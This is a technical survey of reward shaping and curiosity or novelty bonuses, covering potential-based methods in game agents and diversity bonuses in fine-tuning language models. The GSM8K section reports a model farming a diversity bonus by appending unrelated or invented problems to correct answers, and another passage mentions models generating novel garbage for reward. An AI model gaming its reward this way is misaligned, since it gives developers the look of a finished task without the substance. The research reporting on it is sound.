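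Among added rewards that depend only on the state, the action and the next state, potential-based shaping is also the only form that is safe in every environment, apart from trivial changes such as rescaling the task reward. Other forms can be safe in particular environments, but the designer has to know something about how the environment behaves.

In tasks with episodes, the last term doesn't vanish. Suppose the exit of a maze gives a task reward of 1 and has φ = 0, while a pit that also ends the episode gives no task reward and has φ = 5. An agent that falls into the pit on its first step gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the potential, far more than it would get from the exit. The usual remedy (Grześ, 2017) is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

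The theorem is about which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that in Q-learning with a table of values, adding the shaping reward has the same effect as starting the table at φ(s), as long as the agent chooses actions greedily or ε-greedily. The potential therefore works as a first guess at each state's value. The 1999 paper suggested using the true value of each state as the potential, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent.

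### Why curiosity bonuses fall outside the theorem

The proof assumes that the reward for a given move never changes, but a curiosity bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. Forbes and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost none of the curiosity bonuses in use can be written as a function of a single move. Most are also never negative, so there are no negative bonuses to cancel out the positive ones.

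The potential can in principle change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the sum still telescopes if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same version that it received on entering. A replay buffer can easily break this rule. Suppose a room has a potential of 5 when the agent visits it, and γ is 0.9. Entering adds 4.5, and leaving one step later subtracts 5, which is also 4.5 after discounting. If the potential has fallen to 2 by the time the agent learns from the stored visit, and the code recalculates only the reward for entering, the agent gets 1.8 and still loses 4.5, so it learns to avoid the room even though the two rewards should have cancelled.

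Bahrpeyma points out that recalculating both rewards with the current potential makes them cancel again. But because the potential keeps changing, the agent has to learn from a changing reward instead of a fixed one.

### Paying the bonus back within the episode

Forbes and colleagues don't try to build a potential for the bonus by hand. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), pays out the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode and then takes all of it back. If an episode has N steps and F_n is the bonus at step n, the bonus on the last step is replaced by

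−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting, so the discounted bonuses and the final deduction add up to exactly zero. At any point in the episode, their remaining total depends only on bonuses the agent has already received. Later actions can't change that total, so it can't affect which action is best.

The guarantee holds only if episodes end and the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. RND and ICM meet the second condition, but empowerment, a bonus for how much the agent's future actions can influence what happens, generally doesn't.

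PBIM deliberately delays the penalty until the end of the episode, because an agent that realised at once that the penalty always cancels out the bonus would ignore the bonus and explore no better than before. With the delay, the agent follows the bonus for a while and only gradually learns that it is worthless. However, because every episode ends with a large penalty, the agent may also learn to avoid states near the end, which is often where the goal is. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final penalty is zero on average.

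A more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts each bonus, adjusted for discounting, after a delay of D steps chosen by the designer, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. At D = 1, the agent receives F_t − F_(t−1)/γ, which is roughly how much more novel the new state is than the one before. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies is equivalent to some matching rule.

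They tested both methods in an 8 × 8 DoorKey world with episodes of at most 640 steps. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a cell within an episode, which can make stalling worthwhile. If an agent is one step from the goal, in a cell it has visited n times, it loses 1 − γ by waiting a step and gains α/(n + 1). At γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the gain exceeds the loss if the agent has visited the cell no more than three times. The table gives the results for this setting after ten million training steps, apparently from one run per method.

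| Reward | Average steps to the goal | Training steps until then (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | Not learned | – |
| Ordinary bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | Not learned | – |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, D = 10, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| GRM, D = 1, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 |

The ordinary bonus made the agent slow to finish the task, and all the GRM versions removed most of the delay. PBIM did much less well, although it has the same guarantee. The agent didn't learn the task at all unless the average was subtracted, and even then it took about 15 steps longer than the fastest agent. Forbes and colleagues think that a late penalty can mislead the agent so thoroughly that it takes too long to settle on the best policy. In an easier setting, where the agent could learn without a bonus,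 it learned more slowly with PBIM than with the ordinary bonus, perhaps because it found out that the PBIM bonus was worthless before it had solved the task.

Lidayan and colleagues object to deducting the bonus at the end of an episode when the bonus is meant to reflect information. What an agent has learned about a maze is still useful in the next episode, so there is no reason for its value to drop to zero.

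### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

In long episodes, the penalty PBIM applies on the last step can become very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode leads to a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this made PBIM fail in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it never scored a point.

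Their new method, ADOPS, doesn't require the bonus to cancel. It uses separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, like the two value heads of the RND agent, and changes the bonus only when it would reverse a judgement based on task reward. If an action looks worse for the task than what the policy normally does, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse in total. If an action looks at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action also looks at least as good in total.

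Suppose the policy's expected return from the current state is normally 10 in task reward and 4 in bonus, or 14 in total. A risky jump would lower the task reward to 9 but earn a bonus of 5 at once and 3 later, for a total of 17. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus from 5 to just under 2, which brings the total to just under 14. If the immediate bonus had been 1, ADOPS would not have changed it, because the total would have been only 13.

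With this method, different policies can collect different amounts of bonus, which no potential-based method allows. It also works without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions. However, the proof assumes that value estimates are accurate and that the learner never settles on an "unstable" policy, roughly meaning one that could be improved by changing one action in one state.

The second assumption is hard to meet early in training, when exploration matters most. An agent that has found only a small reward nearby will estimate that every step away from it is bad for the task, so ADOPS removes the bonus for those steps. Chen and colleagues' constraint on task reward can limit exploration in the same way. A variant called ADOPES therefore starts with the ordinary bonus and phases in the correction during training, so the guarantee applies only at the end.

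In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues compared ADOPS with RND alone and with three earlier methods that preserve the best policy. Even with its best delay setting, one step, GRM scored significantly below RND alone. PIES, which lowers the bonus weight to zero, did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than RND and clearly beat the earlier methods.

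The advantage over plain RND is less certain. Only ADOPES was significantly better (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method), and that result wouldn't remain significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. A version with half the usual bonus weight learned faster than the others, so the default weight was probably too high. Tuning it might have improved RND too. The experiment also can't show that ADOPS preserved the best policy, because no agent came near the best possible score.

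### Potentials over what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues keep the potential φ but let it depend on the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed since training began. This lets φ measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. The added reward is γφ(history now) − φ(history one step ago). They prove two results, for two kinds of training.

Lidayan and colleagues studied meta-learning, in which an outer learner trains an inner agent to learn new tasks well. They showed that adding a potential-based shaping reward, which is calculated from the change in a quantity called the potential, never changes which inner learning algorithm is best. No other form of added reward can guarantee this for every family of tasks. They tested the result on pairs of levers that gave a reward with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls per pair. The potential was the number of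 pulls of whichever lever had given a reward first. With this shaping reward, the inner agent learned sooner to stick with a good lever, and it still reached the best strategy. When they gave the same number as a plain bonus, the inner agent kept pulling the first lever that had given a reward, even when that was the bad lever and the reward had been luck.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall during training. Within an episode, the sum of the bonuses telescopes, so a policy can gain an advantage only through the potential it ends with. Because the potential can't fall or exceed its limit, it can rise by any given amount, say 0.01, only a finite number of times. After the last such rise, a policy that is best for the sum of both rewards loses less than 0.01 in task reward. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it doesn't specify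 when that last rise happens. It also doesn't cover raw prediction error or the policy's randomness as potentials, because both can fall during training.

Their test in Mountain Car, a standard control task, compares three ways of using the same measurement. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. It loses 1 for every step until it arrives, for at most 200 steps. The designers measured its displacement, which is its distance from the bottom of the valley in either direction. Suppose the displacement goes from 0 to 3, back to 1 and then to 4. Ignoring discounting, the three designs pay as follows:

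| Design | Reward at 3 | Reward at 1 | Reward at 4 | Result over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement as a bonus | 3 | 1 | 4 | The car avoided the goal to keep collecting |
| Displacement as a potential | 3 | −2 | 3 | The car learned no better than without shaping |
| Greatest displacement so far as a potential | 3 | 0 | 1 | The car reached the goal sooner |

The design in the middle row has the classical guarantee but didn't help, possibly because it penalizes the car for rolling back, which the car must do to build up speed. The last design rewards the car only for going farther than ever before. In practice, it used a smoothed maximum because the car sometimes reaches a new height by chance before it has learned to get there reliably.

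This design helped because somebody already knew that displacement matters in Mountain Car. A more general curiosity bonus, such as one based on prediction error, needs more work. For that bonus, Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting the potential into two parts. The first is the error of a fixed model on the current state, which attracts the agent to unfamiliar places. The second is the best accuracy that the agent's own model has reached so far on a fixed set of observations. A television can't raise that accuracy forever, and staying in front of it earns nothing overall from the first part. The designer may replace the fixed model and observations, but only between episodes. The evidence for this version is a small numerical demonstration, so we don't know how well it explores in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*.

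### What the potential may depend on

Claims about the "best policy" differ across these methods, and Bahrpeyma's framework, published in August 2026, classifies the methods by what the changing part of the reward depends on. If the potential follows a fixed timetable, the guarantee holds for the original task with time added to the state. If it depends on visit counts or the agent's beliefs, the guarantee holds once these are also added to the state. Creus Castanyer and colleagues did something similar when they included the counts in the policy's input.

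If the potential depends on the agent's network weights or replay buffer, the guarantee applies only to a much larger process that includes the learner, so the best policies for the original task are no longer guaranteed to stay the best. A potential computed directly from a changing RND error would have this problem. PBIM and GRM avoid it by cancelling whatever bonus the agent received within the episode.

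Bahrpeyma also limits the theorem to rewards that a designer adds to the task reward. A learned reward that replaces the task reward, such as the reward models used to train language models on human preferences, needs a separate proof.

### What a proof about the optimum leaves out

A method can preserve the best policy without helping the agent explore. With a delay of D = 0, for example, GRM subtracts each bonus as soon as it adds it, which is equivalent to leaving the bonus out. The proofs that the best policy is preserved apply to an agent that has finished learning it, and an agent may never get that far. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, PBIM scored zero despite its guarantee, and plain RND, which has no guarantee, outscored all the earlier methods that have one.

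A bonus that eventually vanishes may still last for an entire real training run. Suppose an agent spreads a million steps evenly over 10,000 states and gets a bonus of 0.05/√n on its nth visit to a state. After 100 visits to each state, it still earns a bonus of 0.005 per step. If it also reaches a goal worth 1 every 100 steps, its task reward averages 0.01 per step, so a third of its total reward comes from the bonus. The bonus would fall to 1% of the task reward only after 250,000 visits to each state, or 2.5 billion steps.

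The designer has to test the final policy even if the bonus comes with a proof that it preserves the optimal policy. One way is to save the policy, continue training on task reward alone, and compare the task return before and after. If the return rises clearly, the agent was probably still giving up task reward for the bonus. If it falls, as it did for PIES, the learner still depended on the bonus, and the saved policy is the better one to keep, though it may not be the best possible.

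## Novelty and diversity bonuses in language-model fine-tuning

Most of the agents described so far began with random behaviour and had to find their first reward. A large language model is trained on text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can often already solve some of its training problems. Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to make it more reliable. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model.

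### Why designers add a bonus

RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model writes, and as some answers become more likely, others become rarer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reward alone and then asked it 100 times to recommend a city. It named Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. A model that narrows like this in mathematics keeps trying the same approach, even on problems where it fails.

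Comparing pass@1 with pass@k helps distinguish a better model from a narrower one. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but the first model has a pass@8 of 0.996, while the second model's pass@8 is still 0.5.

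Experimenters usually sample n answers per problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of 64 answers are correct, pass@1 is 0.06 and pass@16 is 0.69.

Researchers disagree about how much RLVR narrows a model. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, cite some work in which the untrained model overtakes the trained one in pass@k at large k, and other work in which longer training lets a model solve new problems. In their own tests, ordinary RLVR raised the pass@1 of a small Qwen3 model by 2.2 percentage points but its pass@64 by only 0.8, which suggests some narrowing. In a Ministral model, however, pass@1 rose by 1.7 points and pass@64 by 3.6.

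### What counts as new in a written answer

A video game agent can count the rooms it has visited, but two texts are almost never identical, so designers need some other measure of novelty. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, treat an answer as new if the model considered its tokens unlikely. For an answer of T tokens, the bonus is

r_bonus = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

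The bonus is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if each had a probability of 0.5. The model already computes these probabilities, so the bonus adds almost no computation. But it rewards unlikely answers whether they are original or nonsense.

Other bonuses compare embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares each correct answer with the other answers from the same batch and with recent correct answers to the same problem. The bonus is 1 minus the similarity to the closest match, so an answer with a similarity of 0.96 earns 0.04.

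DQO, a method from Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, scores a group of answers as a whole by computing the determinant of a matrix of their similarities. For two answers with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. With more answers, it also approaches zero when they form a few tight clusters, even if the clusters are far apart. In practice, DQO takes the logarithm of the determinant after adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix, so that near-identical answers don't produce an enormous negative bonus.

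The city task shows why the clusters matter. When the bonus was the average distance between pairs of answers, the model named New Orleans or Asheville in 85 of 100 answers. When the bonus was the determinant, it named eleven cities, but three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVER, a method that measures diversity directly from the text. It computes either how little an answer's wording overlaps with the other answers in its group or what share of its formulas appears in none of them. On the second measure, an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

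Punjwani and Goldblum use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text. They average these over the answer and apply RND to the average. They also test a bonus adapted from Tuyls and colleagues' work on representation-based exploration. This bonus has nearly the same form as E3B's but keeps its record across problems instead of clearing it after each episode.

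Counting is harder. Dai and colleagues sorted answers into cells by embedding and counted the answers in each cell, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring cells. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead estimate counts with a network. Each time a state occurs, they label it with a random list of +1s and −1s and train the network to predict the label. Since the labels are random, the network can do no better than output the average label for that state. The average of n random +1s and −1s has an expected square of 1/n, so the squared output estimates one over the number of visits. After four visits, for example, it should be about 0.25.

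Their method, MERCI, adds these values over the tokens of an answer and takes the square root of the total. An answer of 400 completely new tokens therefore gets a bonus of 20, whereas summing a 1/√n bonus for each token would give 400. MERCI also filters the bonus, keeping only runs of high-scoring tokens and removing irrelevant material such as stray program code in a mathematical answer. Zhang and colleagues report better results than strong baselines in mathematics and in writing database queries.

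They also point out that writing text involves no random transitions, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. A model solving a mathematics problem therefore has no randomness in its environment to distract it. But it can produce its own noise by writing endless random text, which is always new, much as an agent with a remote control can. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave the bonus to every answer, because the model could earn more reward just by "generating novel garbage".

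### How normalisation cancels the bonus weight

Many of these methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a learner that compares several answers to the same problem instead of estimating values with a separate network. It turns the reward r_i of each answer into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

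Dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny bonus the same advantage as a correct answer. Suppose four answers are all wrong, and one earns a weighted bonus of 0.04 while the others earn none. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.0173, so the advantage of that answer is 0.03/0.0173 = 1.73. A lone correct answer with a reward of 1 in a group of four gets the same advantage.

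| Rewards of the four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| One correct answer: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| All wrong, one with a bonus: 0.04, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two correct, one with a bonus: 1.04, 1, 0, 0 | 1.04, 0.96, −1.00, −1.00 |
| All correct, one with a bonus: 1.04, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

In the second and fourth rows, the bonus weight λ has no effect, because making the bonus ten times smaller also makes the standard deviation ten times smaller and leaves the advantages the same. Picking a low weight to be safe therefore gives no protection in these groups. In the third row, the weight works roughly as intended, because the difference between right and wrong answers sets the scale.

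Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents the problem in the second row but not in the fourth, where training penalizes three correct answers as heavily as three wrong answers in the first row, only because the correct ones were less novel.

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong and samples new ones. This takes a lot of computation. In experiments by Hu, Jia and colleagues, DAPO had to generate about three batches for every training step. DAPO also removes the problems that the model never solves.

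### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found a clear case of bonus farming when they trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The task reward depended only on the final answer, while the diversity bonus depended on the whole text. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated material. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then wrote and began to solve a multiple-choice question about powers of five.

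To reduce the reward for irrelevant text, researchers multiplied the diversity bonus by the similarity between the answer and the original problem. The model got around this by adding text on a related subject. In one answer, it correctly calculated that a man named Bobby spent five hours on lunches and breaks, then invented a second problem about how long Bobby had to walk his dog.

Using a reward model, a network that scores the whole answer instead of checking only the result, stopped the farming. With this reward, DQO increased diversity on GSM8K and raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2%, while pass@1 stayed about the same (76.3% against 76.8%). But RLVR is attractive partly because it needs no reward model, which can have flaws of its own. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reward model limits their method in reasoning tasks.

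A correctness gate, which pays the bonus only for correct answers, would not obviously have helped, because both of these padded answers were correct.

### Limiting what the bonus can do

Dai and colleagues cap the bonus in proportion to the size of the task reward:

r = r_task + ω · min( |r_task|/κ, α · r_bonus )

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. With κ = 4 and ω = 1, for example, a wrong answer with a task reward of −1 can gain at most 0.25, so its total reward stays negative. However, the cap doesn't limit the bonus's effect after normalisation. In a group of wrong answers, the bonuses cancel out if they all reach the cap, but if some are smaller, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even slight differences between them.

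The bonus improved scores only when its weight fell during training. GRPO alone averaged 48.2 on four mathematics benchmarks, and adding the bonus at a constant weight also gave 48.2. Lowering the weight steadily gave 48.7, and lowering it along a cosine curve gave 49.7. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then cut it abruptly, which gave 50.6.

The bonus also kept the model more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones throughout training. In ordinary GRPO training, this difference was present early but later disappeared. Dai and colleagues explain that, among wrong answers, the bonus leaves the confident ones with the lowest reward.

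DIVER limits its diversity bonus with a fixed cap and a falling weight, and adds a correctness gate that gives the bonus only to correct answers. Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared the gate with rewarding diversity in all answers, in wrong answers only, or in all answers with a penalty for length. Without the gate or the length penalty, answers became extremely long, because long texts offered more room for diversity, and test scores fell sharply. The penalty kept answers shorter, but accuracy was still poor, and only the gated version worked well.

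The DIVER paper also claims that the method leaves the best policy unchanged because its bonus is a form of potential-based shaping, where the potential is the diversity of the text generated so far. But in episodic tasks, potential-based shaping requires the potential to be zero at the end of each episode, and DIVER's isn't. Its shaping rewards add up to the diversity of the finished answer (apart from discounting), so different answers earn different totals. If the final potential were zero, the rewards would add up to zero. DIVER therefore works like an ordinary diversity bonus, and its protection comes from the gate, the cap and the falling weight.

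ExTra avoids the normalisation problem by adding the bonus afterwards:

A_final = A_GRPO + γ · r_bonus

The coefficient γ acts as the bonus weight here. If all four answers are correct and only one earns a bonus of 0.04, the advantages at γ = 1 are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0. The designer's choice of weight therefore matters again, as shown by a test on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

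| γ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

At γ = 5, the model did worse than without a bonus, even though the correctness gate was in place throughout. A gate therefore doesn't make a large bonus weight safe.

The way a method measures novelty can also create false novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum calculate RND from the hidden states of the model they are training, so an old answer can look new again after an update changes those states. ExTra and DQO avoid this by using a separate, frozen embedding model. This keeps the measure stable, but it doesn't stop the trained model from padding its answers to farm the bonus, as happened in DQO.

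### What a correctness gate gives up

If a correctness gate limits the bonus to correct answers, the bonus can't guide the model's search on a problem it has never solved. Every answer is wrong, so none earns a bonus, no matter how promising its approach was. Similarly, the agent in the fifteen-fork maze would search no better than at random if it received its bonus only after reaching the exit.

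The bonus can still help indirectly if a model that learns varied methods on solvable problems then uses them on harder ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this by training one model on the more diverse answers from GRPO and another on the less diverse ones. The share of problems that the model failed on every attempt was 3.1 percentage points lower with the more diverse answers. The share it solved on every attempt was also 1.1 points lower, so it was slightly less reliable on easy problems.

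When every answer in a group fails, ExTra also cuts the answers into partial solutions, chooses the one that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and later has the model continue from there. Go-Explore similarly returns to promising states. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts from the start but 5% from a good partial solution, starting from the partial solution raises the chance of at least one success in six attempts from 6% to 26%.

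Low uncertainty is a weak guide to which partial solution is good. Hu, Jia and colleagues tested 600 partial solutions and found a rank correlation of −0.23 between uncertainty and the success rate of the continuations. They chose 22 problems that the model sometimes solved, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on problems it never solves. If the model's chance of success from the start is exactly zero, it is also zero from every partial solution the model could have written.

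Continuing from partial solutions alone raised average pass@1 by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2. The novelty bonus alone raised pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2, and combining the two methods raised them by 4.9 and 6.8. Continuing from partial solutions therefore seems to help mainly when the bonus keeps those solutions varied.

The gate also doesn't fully remove the conflict between the bonus and the task reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. A familiar method always works, while a novel method works 80% of the time and earns a bonus of x when it does. The novel method's expected reward is 0.8(1 + x) − 0.2, which exceeds 1 when x is greater than 0.5. The policy with the highest expected reward would then be wrong a fifth of the time, even though every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one.

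### Separate models for exploring and answering

Designers of game and robot agents have avoided such conflicts by training one policy to explore and another to do the task. Punjwani and Goldblum see an additional reason to do this with language models. A reward for correct mathematics does not measure the model's knowledge of history or medicine, so training could damage this knowledge without lowering the reward.

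Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), starts two models from the same checkpoint. It trains the explorer with DAPO on

r = r_correct + λ · r_novelty (correct answers only) + r_overlong

where r_correct is 1 or −1 and r_overlong is a penalty of up to 1 for answers close to the length limit. The novelty bonus is the RND error on the model's hidden states.

A filter then keeps only the explorer's answers that are correct, finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. If several answers to a problem qualify, it keeps only the shortest, which should also remove most padding of the kind DQO produced. The other model, called the student, learns to imitate up to 500 of these answers and then trains with DAPO on correctness alone, so it never receives a novelty bonus.

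The full version trains several explorers in parallel and repeats the process, with each student becoming the starting point for the next round. It lowers λ from 0.75 in the first round to 0.25 in the fourth. The table gives average scores in percent over five mathematics benchmarks. Every method used 300 reinforcement learning updates except the longer DAPO run, which used 1,200.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@64 | Ministral-3B, pass@1 | Ministral-3B, pass@64 |
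|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

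The bonus slightly lowered every score with a single model, but with separate models even one round beat the longer DAPO run. For a fixed amount of training, extra rounds raised pass@1 more than extra explorers did, and the gains levelled off after about three explorers and four rounds.

Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning seem to matter. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8% with the full one-round procedure. The score was 49.8% both without the filter and when the student only imitated the filtered answers, and 50.1% with DAPO alone. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty measures lowered the five-benchmark average from 48.9 to 48.1 or 47.4, both still above DAPO's 45.6.

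These comparisons don't isolate the contribution of novelty. An explorer trained without a bonus could also supply answers for the filter, and the student might improve simply by imitating short correct solutions before its own training. Directly comparing students of explorers trained with and without the bonus would provide stronger evidence for it.

Punjwani and Goldblum also varied λ in a single round with Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows the average number of different final answers per AIME 2024 problem, which was 8.5 with DAPO alone.

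| λ | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

Each problem has only one correct answer, which means that more than 22 of the different answers the explorer gave per problem at λ = 2 were wrong, on average. The filter kept these from the student, but the student ended up less varied than a model trained with DAPO alone. This may be because an explorer that is wrong more often supplies correct solutions to fewer problems.

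The paper gives conflicting accounts of how this affected the student. According to an appendix, the student didn't inherit the explorer's decline even at a weight of λ = 2, but according to a figure caption, large values of λ harm the student. The student's accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.5. As with the decoupled game agents, the weight still matters because it affects the training data.

To check for lost knowledge, Punjwani and Goldblum tested the models on three knowledge benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and an instruction-following test (IFEval). With the bonus added directly to DAPO, the model scored below the original checkpoint, although it had improved at mathematics. ExpDis avoided this decline. Punjwani and Goldblum call the losses "modest" and only speculate that they would grow in larger training runs.

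DIVER, by contrast, did better than GRPO on questions outside mathematics, even though it adds its bonus to the only model it trains. For example, its best version scored 51.0% on MMLU-Pro, against 47.2% for GRPO. However, DIVER started from a model that scored only 31.5% on that test, so it had less ability to lose than the models that Punjwani and Goldblum used. A bonus doesn't always damage other abilities, but a designer who adds one should test those abilities before and after training.

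### Results that are hard to compare

Results also differ across methods on whether a bonus helps a single model. The table shows average pass@1 on mathematics benchmarks and includes only the novelty part of ExTra.

| Bonus | Which answers earn it | Added before or after normalisation | Starting model | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDE, unlikely tokens | All, with a cap | Before | Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.2 | 50.6 |
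| DIVER, wording and formulas | Correct only | Before | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| ExTra, embeddings | Correct only | After | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.1 | 51.1 |
| RND on hidden states, added to DAPO | Correct only | Before | Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6 | 45.1 |

The bonus that Punjwani and Goldblum used as a baseline for ExpDis was the only one in the table that didn't help. It had a constant weight of 0.5, and Dai and colleagues found no average gain from a constant weight either. The comparison may therefore overstate the need for separate models. A fairer test would give the single model a bonus that falls during training, as the full version of ExpDis does for its explorers.

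The gains in the table come from different models, training settings and benchmarks, so they don't show which bonus is best. Even without a bonus, the ranking of learners differs between papers. Punjwani and Goldblum found DAPO the strongest of three, while Hu, Jia and colleagues measured a lower pass@16 for DAPO than for GRPO (63.6 against 66.4) after training the same size of Qwen3 model. One possible reason is the length limit during training, which was 32,768 tokens in the first study and 4,096 in the second.

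All four papers use problems from AIME and MATH, but they share no test of exploration that keeps the starting model, training problems and computing budget the same. ExpDis, the most recent method, was compared with learners without a bonus and with its own variants, but not with CDE, DIVER or ExTra.

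## What a curious agent does about danger and irreversible loss

A bad answer does almost no harm to a language model in training, but a robot exploring a staircase may fall and break. The curiosity bonuses described so far have no term for harm, so whether a curious agent is careful depends largely on what it can expect to see after an accident.

### Why curious agents learned to stay alive

In the *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues found that agents trained on the bonus alone avoided dying. They had first removed the signal that tells the learner when an episode ends, because it can also teach an agent to survive. Training code usually includes this signal, and the learner then counts all reward after the end as zero, so any steady positive reward becomes a reward for survival. In *Breakout*, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough for a high score, without any curiosity. A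 steady negative reward makes the agent end the episode as fast as it can.

Without the end-of-game signal, the agent's bonus return includes curiosity bonuses from the next game, so death is an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death is usually boring because it sends the agent back to the familiar start of the game.

If an agent's bonus return continues after death, dying only sets it back by the time it takes to return to where it was, as with the risky jump to a secret room described earlier. This delay matters more the farther the agent is from the start. Suppose the agent can stay where it is and collect bonuses worth 30, or try a jump that succeeds half the time and leads to a room worth 50. If the bonus return stops at death, the jump is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the agent stays. Now suppose the return continues after death, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the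 way back from the start takes 50 steps without a bonus. A failed jump still leaves the agent with 30 × 0.99^50, or about 18, so the jump is worth 25 + 9 = 34 and the agent takes it. If the way back takes 500 steps, a failed jump leaves the agent with only about 0.2, so it stays. The agent therefore takes more risks near the start than far from it, however serious the accident would be.

### Why agents also played with skulls

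In the paper that introduced RND, Burda and colleagues describe behaviour that looks reckless in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once the agent had collected all the task reward it knew how to get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that the agent stays near danger because dangerous states are hard to reach, so it has seen few of them. Under a 1/√n bonus, for example, a step beside the skull after 100 visits earns ten times as much as a step on a safe ledge after 10,000. Over one long episode, many peaks in the RND bonus came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, which fits this explanation, but they didn't test it.

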